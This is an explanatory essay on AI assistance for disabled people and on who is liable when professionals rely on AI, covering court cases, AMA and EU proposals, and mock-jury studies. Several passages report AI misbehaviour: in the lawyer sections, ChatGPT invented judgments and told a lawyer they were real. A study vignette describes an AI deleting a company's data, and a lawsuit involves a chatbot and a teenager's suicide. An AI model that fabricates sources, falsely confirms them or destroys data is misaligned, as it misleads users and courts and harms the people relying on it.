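Facilitated communication is a cautionary example. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. A facilitator supported the hand or arm of a person who could hardly speak, usually because of autism, while that person typed. Fluent sentences appeared, and parents believed they were learning for the first time what their children felt. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, and authorities separated families because of them.

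Simple tests settled the matter. In one, published in 1993, Wheeler and colleagues worked with 12 people with autism at a centre in New York State. Each participant looked at a picture and then typed its name with a facilitator's support. Neither could see what the other was shown. Sometimes the two pictures were the same, sometimes they differed, and sometimes the facilitator saw none. The participants never named a picture that only they had seen, and when the pictures differed, they often named the facilitator's. The facilitators, most of them sincere, had been steering the participants' hands without knowing it.

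AI can similarly put words in someone's mouth. Suppose a woman who cannot speak types "hospital no Tuesday" into a program that expands short notes. It might write "I don't want to go to hospital on Tuesday" or "I have no hospital appointment on Tuesday". Either will sound like her, and if the program has read her calendar, it will choose the version that fits the calendar.

She has an important advantage over the people in Wheeler's study because she typed the three words herself and the program can keep them. If she understands the sentence, she can also reject it. If there is doubt, a helper can repeat the old test by showing her something the program has no information about. With 20 pictures and four possible answers for each, she would get about five right by guessing, and 12 or more less than once in 1,000 attempts. It would be insulting to ask this of every disabled person who uses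 AI to write, and people who can't speak have suffered enough disbelief already. But the test is justified before anyone acts on an accusation or a consent to surgery if she has no other way to confirm it, though a yes-or-no question is usually enough.

### Help that leaves the decision with the person

A person can also need help with the decision itself. Many countries have dealt with this through guardianship, in which someone else decides. Under Article 12 of the United Nations disability convention, adopted in 2006, disabled people instead have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and to act on them, for example by signing a lease. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though in 2015 Texas passed a law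 recognising supported decision-making agreements, and other states followed.

Under a supported decision-making agreement, a man with an intellectual disability might ask his sister to explain a lease, lay out the options and tell the landlord what he decides, but she may not decide for him. If he signs the lease, he owes the rent. This is a useful model for AI because it treats a decision made with help as the person's own, so he keeps both the right to choose and responsibility for the choice.

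The convention also requires safeguards to ensure that support respects the person's will and preferences and is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. A chatbot whose maker earns a commission on phone contracts would fail the conflict-of-interest requirement. Undue influence is harder to detect. If the man always accepts the first contract the chatbot shows him, the order may be determining his choice. An adviser could check by showing him the same contracts in a different order and seeing whether he still picks the same one.

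The UN committee that monitors the convention wants states to abolish substitute decision-making. Critics reply that some people, such as those in a coma, cannot express any preference and would be left unprotected if no one could decide for them. They have a point, and English law still allows others to decide in a person's best interests once all practicable help to make the decision themselves has failed. An AI system that predicts what such a person would have wanted is not supporting that person's decision, so someone else has to make the decision and answer for it.

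### An exemption, or a rule that needs none

Lawmakers can protect disabled users by exempting them from a restriction, or by writing the restriction narrowly enough that it doesn't cover them. There is an example of each in Britain's debate about smart glasses.

On 30 November 2026 the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, called for restrictions on sales of camera glasses. In *Stop the SpecsOffenders*, the party says buyers should need a certificate of vision impairment or evidence of an assessment by a National Health Service low-vision professional. Self (2026), in *Lib Dems*, adds that passing the glasses on to anyone else would be an offence, and that a minister had said the government was looking at restricting sales "to certain users". The plan addresses a real harm, as men have used the glasses to film women secretly and post the videos online.

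But its exemption covers only people with poor sight. SmarterArticles describes Colin Hughes, who has muscular dystrophy and can't pick up a phone, so he uses voice commands to make calls and take photographs with the glasses. It also mentions a man who can barely read and has the glasses read out the small print on his tablets. Neither man would qualify on these grounds. In Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026), Hughes accepts the concerns about privacy but objects to blanket restrictions. Any list of permitted conditions will leave out somebody with a good claim because its writers did not think of them.

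A rule about conduct avoids this. Press reports in August said that the pub chain Wetherspoon had banned the glasses. The company denied this in UC Today's *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports*, saying it simply expects people not to record others covertly, with glasses or phones. Under that rule, a blind customer can have the glasses read the menu aloud without asking anyone. The rule is hard to enforce because bar staff can't tell whether a camera is running. The Liberal Democrats have separately called for lights and shutter sounds that nobody can switch off. These would help, and the sound would also warn a blind person who can't see the light.

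Claiming an exemption also reveals a disability. American employers must keep medical information confidential, but colleagues draw conclusions when one person may use a tool that the rest may not. If only people with sight loss could buy camera glasses, anyone who saw a pair would know the wearer had sight loss. Some wearers might welcome that, since it would show they weren't there to film anyone, and a 2016 experiment by Profita and colleagues found that people were more accepting of a head-worn device when they knew its user was disabled. Others like the glasses because they look ordinary. Paul Arnold of the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, has spoken about his severe visual impairment and how smart glasses help him, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *A fresh forward look from the ICO*. People with less secure jobs may reasonably prefer not to disclose a disability.

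Suppose ten people in an office of 100 have dyslexia, and four of them have told their manager. If the office bans AI drafting but exempts people with dyslexia, the exemption helps only those four. A rule that lets everyone draft with AI, provided they check the facts and answer for the result, helps all ten, and nobody has to explain why they want to use it. The other 90 will use it too, but that does no harm in itself if the office only needs accurate reports.

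An exam can be different, because its purpose is to compare people. Testing researchers ask whether an accommodation helps disabled candidates more than others. If dictation software raises dyslexic students' marks by 12 points and everyone else's by one, a university can safely offer it to all. If a chatbot raises everyone's marks by 12 points, it is probably doing the work the exam was meant to test. Extra time often falls between the two, since many students without a disability would also do better with it. An individual exemption is fairer than a general rule in that case, even though the student must provide proof. The university can at least limit who learns of the disability by having a disability office approve the request and tell the examiner only which software the candidate may use.

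## Court decisions and proposals on professional liability

By October 2026, a public database listed more than 2,000 court decisions about legal filings that contained material invented by AI. Published rulings on doctors who relied on software are rare, and the best known concerns a man who died in 2015. Lawyers therefore know fairly well what will happen if they fail to check a chatbot's output, but doctors mostly have to guess how a court would treat their reliance on software. Doctors' groups and some lawmakers want legislation to settle that question before the courts do.

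### The HeartWise decision

Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Alabama to have his heart checked. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise. HeartWise's staff entered the results into its software, which was much simpler than today's AI and marked each result as normal or abnormal according to fixed protocols.

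The software's report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images themselves. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's ruling of May 2023 ended the negligence claim against HeartWise (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*). Under clause 2.4 of the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, gives this clause as the reason HeartWise escaped liability, but the court had several reasons.

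The court used the licence to work out who had agreed to do what. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply accurate protocols. The doctors had to interpret the scans, make the diagnosis and decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The widow accused HeartWise of failing at the doctors' tasks. She neither alleged nor had evidence that it had entered the wrong data or used inaccurate protocols. Her own cardiologist said he was not criticising HeartWise, because the program suited people in their fifties and the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. The court added that her complaint was really about medical care, which falls under a statute that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise.

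A clause like this therefore gives less protection than it appears to. The widow relied on an earlier case in which a vending machine electrocuted a child. The distributor had allegedly agreed by contract to keep the machine safe, and the court let a jury decide whether the distributor should have foreseen the injury. The court in Sampson's case did not reject that principle and agreed that a mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient. A patient who could prove that the protocols were wrong might still win.

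The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its advertising, which promised a "360-degree view" of a person's health. One justice dissented on this point because Sampson had written on a form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. A company that tells doctors its program is only a screening tool may still be liable for telling patients that it does more. The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors went back to the trial court because those defendants had never asked for dismissal.

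Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. But the user dealt with the app directly, without a doctor or lawyer in between, so the ruling gives little indication of how a court would divide responsibility for a decision a professional made with AI's help.

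### Lawyers who cite invented judgments

In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger sued an airline over an injured knee, and his lawyers cited judgments that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and believed its answer. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations after the airline's lawyers could not find them. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it did not.

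In June 2025, the High Court in England dealt together with two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In Ayinde, a barrister had cited five fake judgments in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other case, 18 of the authorities cited were fake, and the solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who cite fake authorities risk prosecution for contempt of court. It also said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such citations, which extends responsibility beyond whoever signs the document.

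American courts were still imposing penalties in 2026. In February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief she had drafted partly with AI and not properly checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. This fits the experiments in which reminding people of their responsibility did little to make them check.

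Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the database of these decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 of them at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). The total grew by about five a day between those dates.

### Why a wrong diagnosis is a harder case

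Lawyers who cite invented judgments are easy to hold accountable. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a judgment exists, and the court can punish the lawyer without asking whether the citation harmed anybody.

A client who wants compensation has to prove much more, usually that the case would have succeeded with competent work. The passenger in Mata would have struggled to show this, because the judge dismissed his claim for being filed too late. Thousands of sanctions decisions therefore give little guidance on when a lawyer who relied on AI has to compensate a client.

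Suppose an AI system tells a doctor that a patient's chest pain is acid reflux, and it turns out to be heart disease. The doctor could not have looked up the right answer in a database. To prove carelessness, the patient needs an expert witness to say that a competent doctor would have rejected the suggestion, and the defence will probably find another expert who says the opposite. The patient must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm.

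Suing the AI's maker may be no easier. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, tells Medical Brief that patients may have trouble getting information about how the product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design, and proving that the AI caused the harm.

Some legal errors are more like the wrong diagnosis, such as citing a real judgment for something it does not say. Legal research products that search a database of real documents before writing an answer still produced false or unsupported statements 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library. Current products may do better. A lawyer has to read and understand the judgment to catch this kind of error. Charlotin's database lists misrepresented material separately from fabricated material. For a Maryland case from January 2026, it lists one invented judgment, one fabricated exhibit or submission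 and four misrepresented ones, and shows no penalty for the lawyer.

### What published cases cannot show

The database cannot show how often lawyers fail to check AI, because it covers only decisions in which a court dealt with invented content. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin as saying that the wider universe of fake citations and AI use is "necessarily" larger. If nobody notices a fake citation, or the lawyer quietly withdraws the brief, there may be no decision to record. It is also unknown how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. If lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents while the database gained about 1,500 cases, and each case came from one of those documents, courts would have recorded a problem in about one document in 670. If they filed ten million, the rate would be about one in 6,700.

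The growth in the count is also hard to interpret. More lawyers may be careless, but more people are using AI, opponents have learned to look for fakes, and Charlotin may be finding more of the older decisions. The count includes both lawyers and people who represented themselves.

Medicine, by contrast, has few rulings, but doctors may follow bad advice from AI more often than that suggests, because patients may never learn that a doctor used it and many malpractice claims end in confidential settlements. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School told Medical Brief that courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues but take a long time. In the Sampson case, the patient died in 2015, his widow sued in 2017, and the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in 2023 without finally deciding whether the doctors were negligent. At that pace, a patient injured by an AI system's advice in 2026 would get a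 ruling in 2034, when the system would probably no longer be in use.

### The doctor's bind

Doctors can face a claim whether they follow an AI's advice or reject it. According to Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, a doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for relying on it too much, and one who ignores a correct warning may be liable for failing to act on it. The American Medical Association (AMA) has also treated liability for the "use or non-use" of AI as an open question.

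Under current law, a doctor takes a greater legal risk by following unusual AI advice than by ignoring it. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and an AI system recommends 20 for a particular patient. A doctor who gives 10 will probably win in court because that is ordinary practice, even if 20 would have been better, while a doctor who gives 20 is exposed to liability if the AI was wrong. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they were going to do anyway. Using it that way lowers their legal risk but wastes the advice most likely to improve on current practice.

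The position could reverse as practice changes. If most competent doctors come to follow the program, the doctor who gives 10 milligrams will have to justify that dose. A court should apply the standard from the time of the treatment, but expert witnesses may honestly disagree about what that standard was if practice was changing then.

A court could even require doctors to use AI that most of them do not yet use. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the disease could cause blindness. Few courts have followed that decision, but a similar argument is plausible for breast screening, because a large randomised trial has shown that radiologists find more cancers with AI. The argument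 would be much weaker for a chatbot that has done well only on written cases.

Doctors can protect themselves to some extent by recording their reasons. If a radiologist dismisses an AI's flag because the same mark appeared unchanged on a scan five years earlier, a one-line note shows that she considered it. Someone using AI as a prosthesis has no such reasons to record, because they cannot judge the answer themselves. A cardiologist in that position with a question about a rare skin disease can refer the patient to a dermatologist, and if one is nearby, the negligence may lie in failing to do so.

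### A shield for doctors

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of how AI is built and used is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

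Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in software contracts, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court orders a software maker to pay $600,000 and a hospital $400,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the maker, it would pay the full $1 million. The maker would then have less reason to prevent future errors, regardless of how the court had divided fault.

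In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product that they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be liable for the resulting errors. These demands go beyond its position in 2023, when it held that physicians' liability should be limited and follow current legal approaches (HIT Consultant, 2023).

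The AMA's best argument is that a doctor may be unable to check what information an AI system used. The system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the hospital also requires the doctor to use the system, the doctor chose neither the tool nor the data.

How much this protects doctors depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell doctors to verify every result, a doctor who had no time to do so has not used the product as intended and loses protection when she most needs it. If the phrase only means using the software for the right kind of patient, it could protect a doctor who ignored an obvious mistake. A better law would make protection depend on whether the doctor had the information, skill and time to catch the error. That would protect the doctor with the hidden laboratory result but not one who approved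 a letter in eight seconds.

Patients could also lose by the change, because they would have to sue a company instead of bringing an ordinary malpractice claim, and would face all the difficulties of proof that Cohen describes. Compulsory insurance ensures that the company can pay, but the patient still has to prove that it is liable. The shield would be easier to defend if the same law made developers hand over their test results and error records to injured patients.

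Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify the systems' flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### A shield for developers

A bill in the US Senate would protect the developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. According to the text of U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for errors that its product makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to:

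- publish a description of the product's training data, testing and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour;
- give professionals clear documentation of its known failures and appropriate uses;
- update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, or lose immunity for later harm that the missing update causes.

Developers could withhold trade secrets from the published material only if the secrets were unrelated to safety. They would get no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients could still sue them for fraud under state law, as Sampson's widow did.

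*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that professionals would keep their existing duty to verify the AI's output and stand behind their advice. This duty is reasonable for a lawyer who can look up a citation, but much less so for a doctor whose software finds patterns that no person can see. The developer's disclosure would help her decide whether to use the product at all, but the developer would have little financial reason to make a failure less frequent once it had documented that failure as the law requires.

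The bill also defines a professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using AI. An injured patient who wanted to sue the developer would therefore have reason to argue that the doctor had followed the software blindly, so that the immunity did not apply. The developer would have to argue that the doctor had exercised independent judgment. A court might have to hold a trial about automation bias to decide whom the patient could sue.

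The bill has made no visible progress. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee, and Steptoe's (2026) selective list of federal AI bills, updated in August, shows only one as enacted, a law about intimate images and deepfakes. The RISE Act's proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

If Congress passed both this bill and the AMA's shield, some patients would have nobody to sue. The shield would protect the doctor because she used the product as intended, and the bill would protect the developer because a professional used it. The patient could then sue only the hospital, and perhaps not even the hospital if it had only made the software available.

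### The two European directives

The European Union has made it easier to sue makers of software and AI. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes both as products, and claimants need not prove that the maker was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Several of its provisions address the difficulties that Cohen describes. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, once the patient has shown that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

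The maker also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it cannot reduce that liability on the ground that someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. A clause like HeartWise's might still help show the product's intended purpose, but it could not by itself defeat the claim. The maker may be able to recover part of the compensation from the doctor or hospital afterwards.

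The directive covers people who never used the product. The landlady's guest could in principle claim compensation from the maker of the app that failed to mention the broken glass, but would still have to establish that the app was defective. The directive covers only some kinds of loss, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of data. A nurse who was wrongly refused a loan could not use it to claim for the cost of borrowing elsewhere.

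The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who have to prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a person's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Whether to revive the directive was again in dispute in October 2026.

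The argument for reviving it is that the product directive leaves gaps, including many financial losses and claims against organisations that use AI carelessly. The argument against is that courts have not yet applied the product directive or most of the AI Act, so nobody knows how large those gaps will be.

But reviving the old text would do little for assisted decisions. Its preamble said that harm from a human decision need not be covered when the AI had only provided information or advice, because the harm could be traced to a person. This assumes that the person was at fault, but the hurried radiologist may not have been. A new version would be more useful if it covered harm from advice that the user could not reasonably have checked.

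### Insurance for an AI that renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial that removes the human decision from some prescription renewals. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes others, such as addictive painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handles that class on its own.

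Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system, which makes it clearer who would pay than in most assisted decisions. A doctor can't be blamed for missing an error if no doctor was meant to check. The insurer also has a reason to examine the system before covering it and to raise the premium if claims come in. A court would still need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and the obvious one is what a competent doctor renewing the same prescription would have done.

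Doctronic charges about $4 for a renewal. If the average successful claim costs $500,000, that fee can cover the claims only if fewer than one renewal in 125,000 leads to a payment, even before any other expenses. That level of safety may be achievable for a stable patient on a familiar drug. It would be much harder for a system that made new diagnoses. If an insurer refused to cover such a system at a low premium, that would be useful evidence about its risk.

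The AMA has warned that using AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients. A doctor might notice that someone asking for more blood pressure tablets looks ill, while a program that relies only on patients' answers could miss it. But a doctor who approves a renewal in a few seconds would probably miss it too, so it is fairer to compare the program with how doctors actually handle renewals.

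### Who would pay for the missed tumour

Suppose the hospital employs the radiologist whose software outlined nothing and requires her to use that software. Most competent radiologists would have seen the tumour, and the delay caused $500,000 of harm. Suppose also that a faulty update had made the software miss tumours on scans from one brand of scanner.

| Rule or proposal | Who would probably pay |
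|---|---|
| Current American law | The radiologist's insurer or the hospital, and the maker if the patient proves a defect |
| AMA's November proposal | The maker and the hospital, if she used the software as intended |
| RISE Act | The radiologist's insurer or the hospital, but not the maker if it met the bill's conditions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker for the defect, and the hospital or radiologist under national negligence law |
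| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | No change, because a person read the scan |
| Insurance on Utah's model | The maker's insurer, but only if the software had read the scan alone |

The patient does best under the European rules, which offer two possible sources of payment and some help in proving the claim against the maker. Under the RISE Act, the maker of the faulty update might pay nothing, although it was best placed to prevent the same error in hundreds of hospitals. The AMA's proposal would make the maker pay, but might excuse a radiologist who missed something most of her colleagues would have seen. Since the maker and the radiologist both contributed to the harm, a good rule would make each pay part of the cost.

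Without a defect or negligence, the patient would probably get nothing under any of these rules. Only a no-fault compensation fund would help. If one scan in 50,000 led to such an injury and the average payment was $250,000, a charge of $5 a scan would cover the payments. The fund would compensate patients but hold nobody to account unless it charged hospitals and makers more when their error rates were high.

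## How jurors, patients and colleagues judge AI-assisted work

Few malpractice claims involving AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. Other experiments ask patients, clients and colleagues what they think of someone who has used AI. People often judge identical work differently depending on what the AI did, or just on whether they know AI was involved.

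### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in the version given to 652 participants and a lung cancer in the version given to the other 682. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

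| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was higher than with no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist got no significant benefit. The radiologist whose software outlined nothing could therefore expect jurors to judge her about as they would if she had worked alone.

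Bernstein thinks people fall into the trap of believing that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). But it isn't unreasonable to count a correct AI flag against a radiologist who missed a bleed. The flag gave her a reason to look again, and it is some evidence that the bleed was visible. Participants couldn't judge the scan themselves, so they had little else to go on.

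Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case. The researchers suggest that people become more forgiving of a human's mistake when reminded that the AI makes mistakes too. That fits the 50% figure, but the 1% figure makes the AI look good. It may have helped because a bleed that such reliable software missed was probably hard to see. In the cancer case the error rates made less difference, and with only about 136 people in each group, the gaps could easily be due to chance.

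A false alarm rate of 50% is also a strange defence, because it means a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a very good reason to look carefully. Flags can be far less reliable in breast screening. Only about 8 in 1,000 of the Scottish service's flags on scans that its readers had cleared led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist sued over one of those flags would have a much better defence.

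### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

A second experiment by the same group, published in March 2026, changed what the radiologist did. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist reported none. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, which is close to the figure for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment.

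The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. Participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for an independent judgment, or just for the extra effort, even though missing a bleed twice is arguably worse than missing it once. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changed both the order and the number of readings. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would have helped. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

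In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the lower legal risk of a first reading without AI against the extra time it takes. If a hospital reads 20,000 scans a year and the first reading adds two minutes to each, the extra time costs about $133,000 a year at $200 an hour. If the hospital faces one $500,000 lawsuit every two years over an AI flag that a radiologist dismissed, and the first reading lowers its chance of losing from 75% to 53%, it saves about $55,000 a year. The hospital in this example would need another reason to pay for the extra reading, such as better accuracy.

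### Pressure to defer or to order more tests

The mock-jury results show how AI could encourage defensive medicine, the practice of ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag and the case goes to trial, the jury may side with the patient about three times in four. If she accepts a false flag, the patient usually has an unnecessary scan and an anxious week, and is much less likely to sue.

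A radiologist might examine an AI flag carefully and think there is one chance in 1,000 that it is right. If a follow-up scan costs $500, scanning every such patient costs $500,000 for each abnormality found. A health system might reasonably decide to spend that money elsewhere. But the radiologist has a reason to order the scan, because she bears some of the risk of a lawsuit and doesn't pay for the scan herself. Baird told Penn State Health News that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises health care costs for everyone.

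This is an argument about incentives, since neither experiment measured what radiologists do. The readers in the Swedish and Scottish screening studies rarely deferred to the AI, recalling fewer than 5% of the women whom only it had flagged. But Sweden compensates injured patients mainly through no-fault insurance, and its radiologists have less to fear from lawsuits than American radiologists, who may behave differently.

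If a radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result, she might feel less pressure to order another scan she thought pointless, because she could show her independent reading. A hospital could also record how often the AI's flags are wrong, so that its lawyers could show the records to a jury.

### Doctors who reject a recommended treatment

An earlier experiment, run in March 2020, looked at a treatment decision instead of a diagnosis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the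 same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. It added German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
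|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In 2020, participants scored a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points, so the AI's support mattered more to these participants than medical custom did.

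This agrees with the radiology experiments. The treatment always did harm, so a doctor who accepted the AI's advice had followed bad advice, and a doctor who rejected it had apparently turned down good advice. Participants judged the doctor who rejected the advice more harshly. In court, automation bias may therefore be less risky for a doctor than wrongly rejecting an AI's advice.

The result also conflicts with Price, Gerke and Cohen's prediction that following unusual AI advice would expose a doctor to more liability than ignoring it. Americans rated accepting the unusual dose slightly higher than rejecting it in 2020, and about the same in 2023. But in a real trial, the patient's expert would explain what five times the normal dose of a chemotherapy drug might do to someone, and participants heard no such testimony.

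Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication. The American pattern did hold, but the effect was much smaller. The AI's support made a difference of 0.42 points among Americans in 2023, about a third of the difference in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed. Either way, the 2020 figures are a poor guide to how much weight a jury would give an AI's advice today.

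The German physicians were the most lenient group overall and rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. They may know more about when an unusual dose makes sense, or they may sympathise with a colleague, which might worry a patient suing in Germany.

### What a real trial would add

Participants in these experiments read about a page and answer alone. Real jurors hear witnesses for days, see the patient or the family, and then have to agree with each other.

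Expert witnesses would probably reduce the AI's influence in the radiology cases. The patient's expert would say that any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and the defence's expert would say that many would have missed it. Their testimony would give jurors better evidence of how visible the bleed was than the AI's flag does. But the patient's lawyer could also mention the flag far more often than a short vignette does.

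Deliberation could increase the effect. If 12 jurors formed their first opinions independently, at the rates in the brain bleed experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient in about 56% of trials without AI, and in about 92% when the radiologist had dismissed an AI flag. If the initial majority usually prevails, the 17-point gap between individual jurors would grow to about 36 points between verdicts. Discussion might also shrink the gap, for example if one juror knows how often such software raises false alarms.

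Real jurors may also understand less than the participants in the main analysis. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed their experiment for failing comprehension questions. A court can't exclude confused jurors so easily, though the results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

These experiments still matter to the many cases that never reach a jury, because lawyers settle claims based on what they think a jury would do. The experiments are better evidence of which way a dismissed AI flag shifts jurors' judgments than of how large the shift is.

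### Blaming the AI itself

Some jurors would like to blame the AI, though the law doesn't allow it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a system deleting a company's data. They could blame the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, or the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

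The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the injury was worth $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $75,000. If the company had taken over the AI's share, the victim would have received $90,000.

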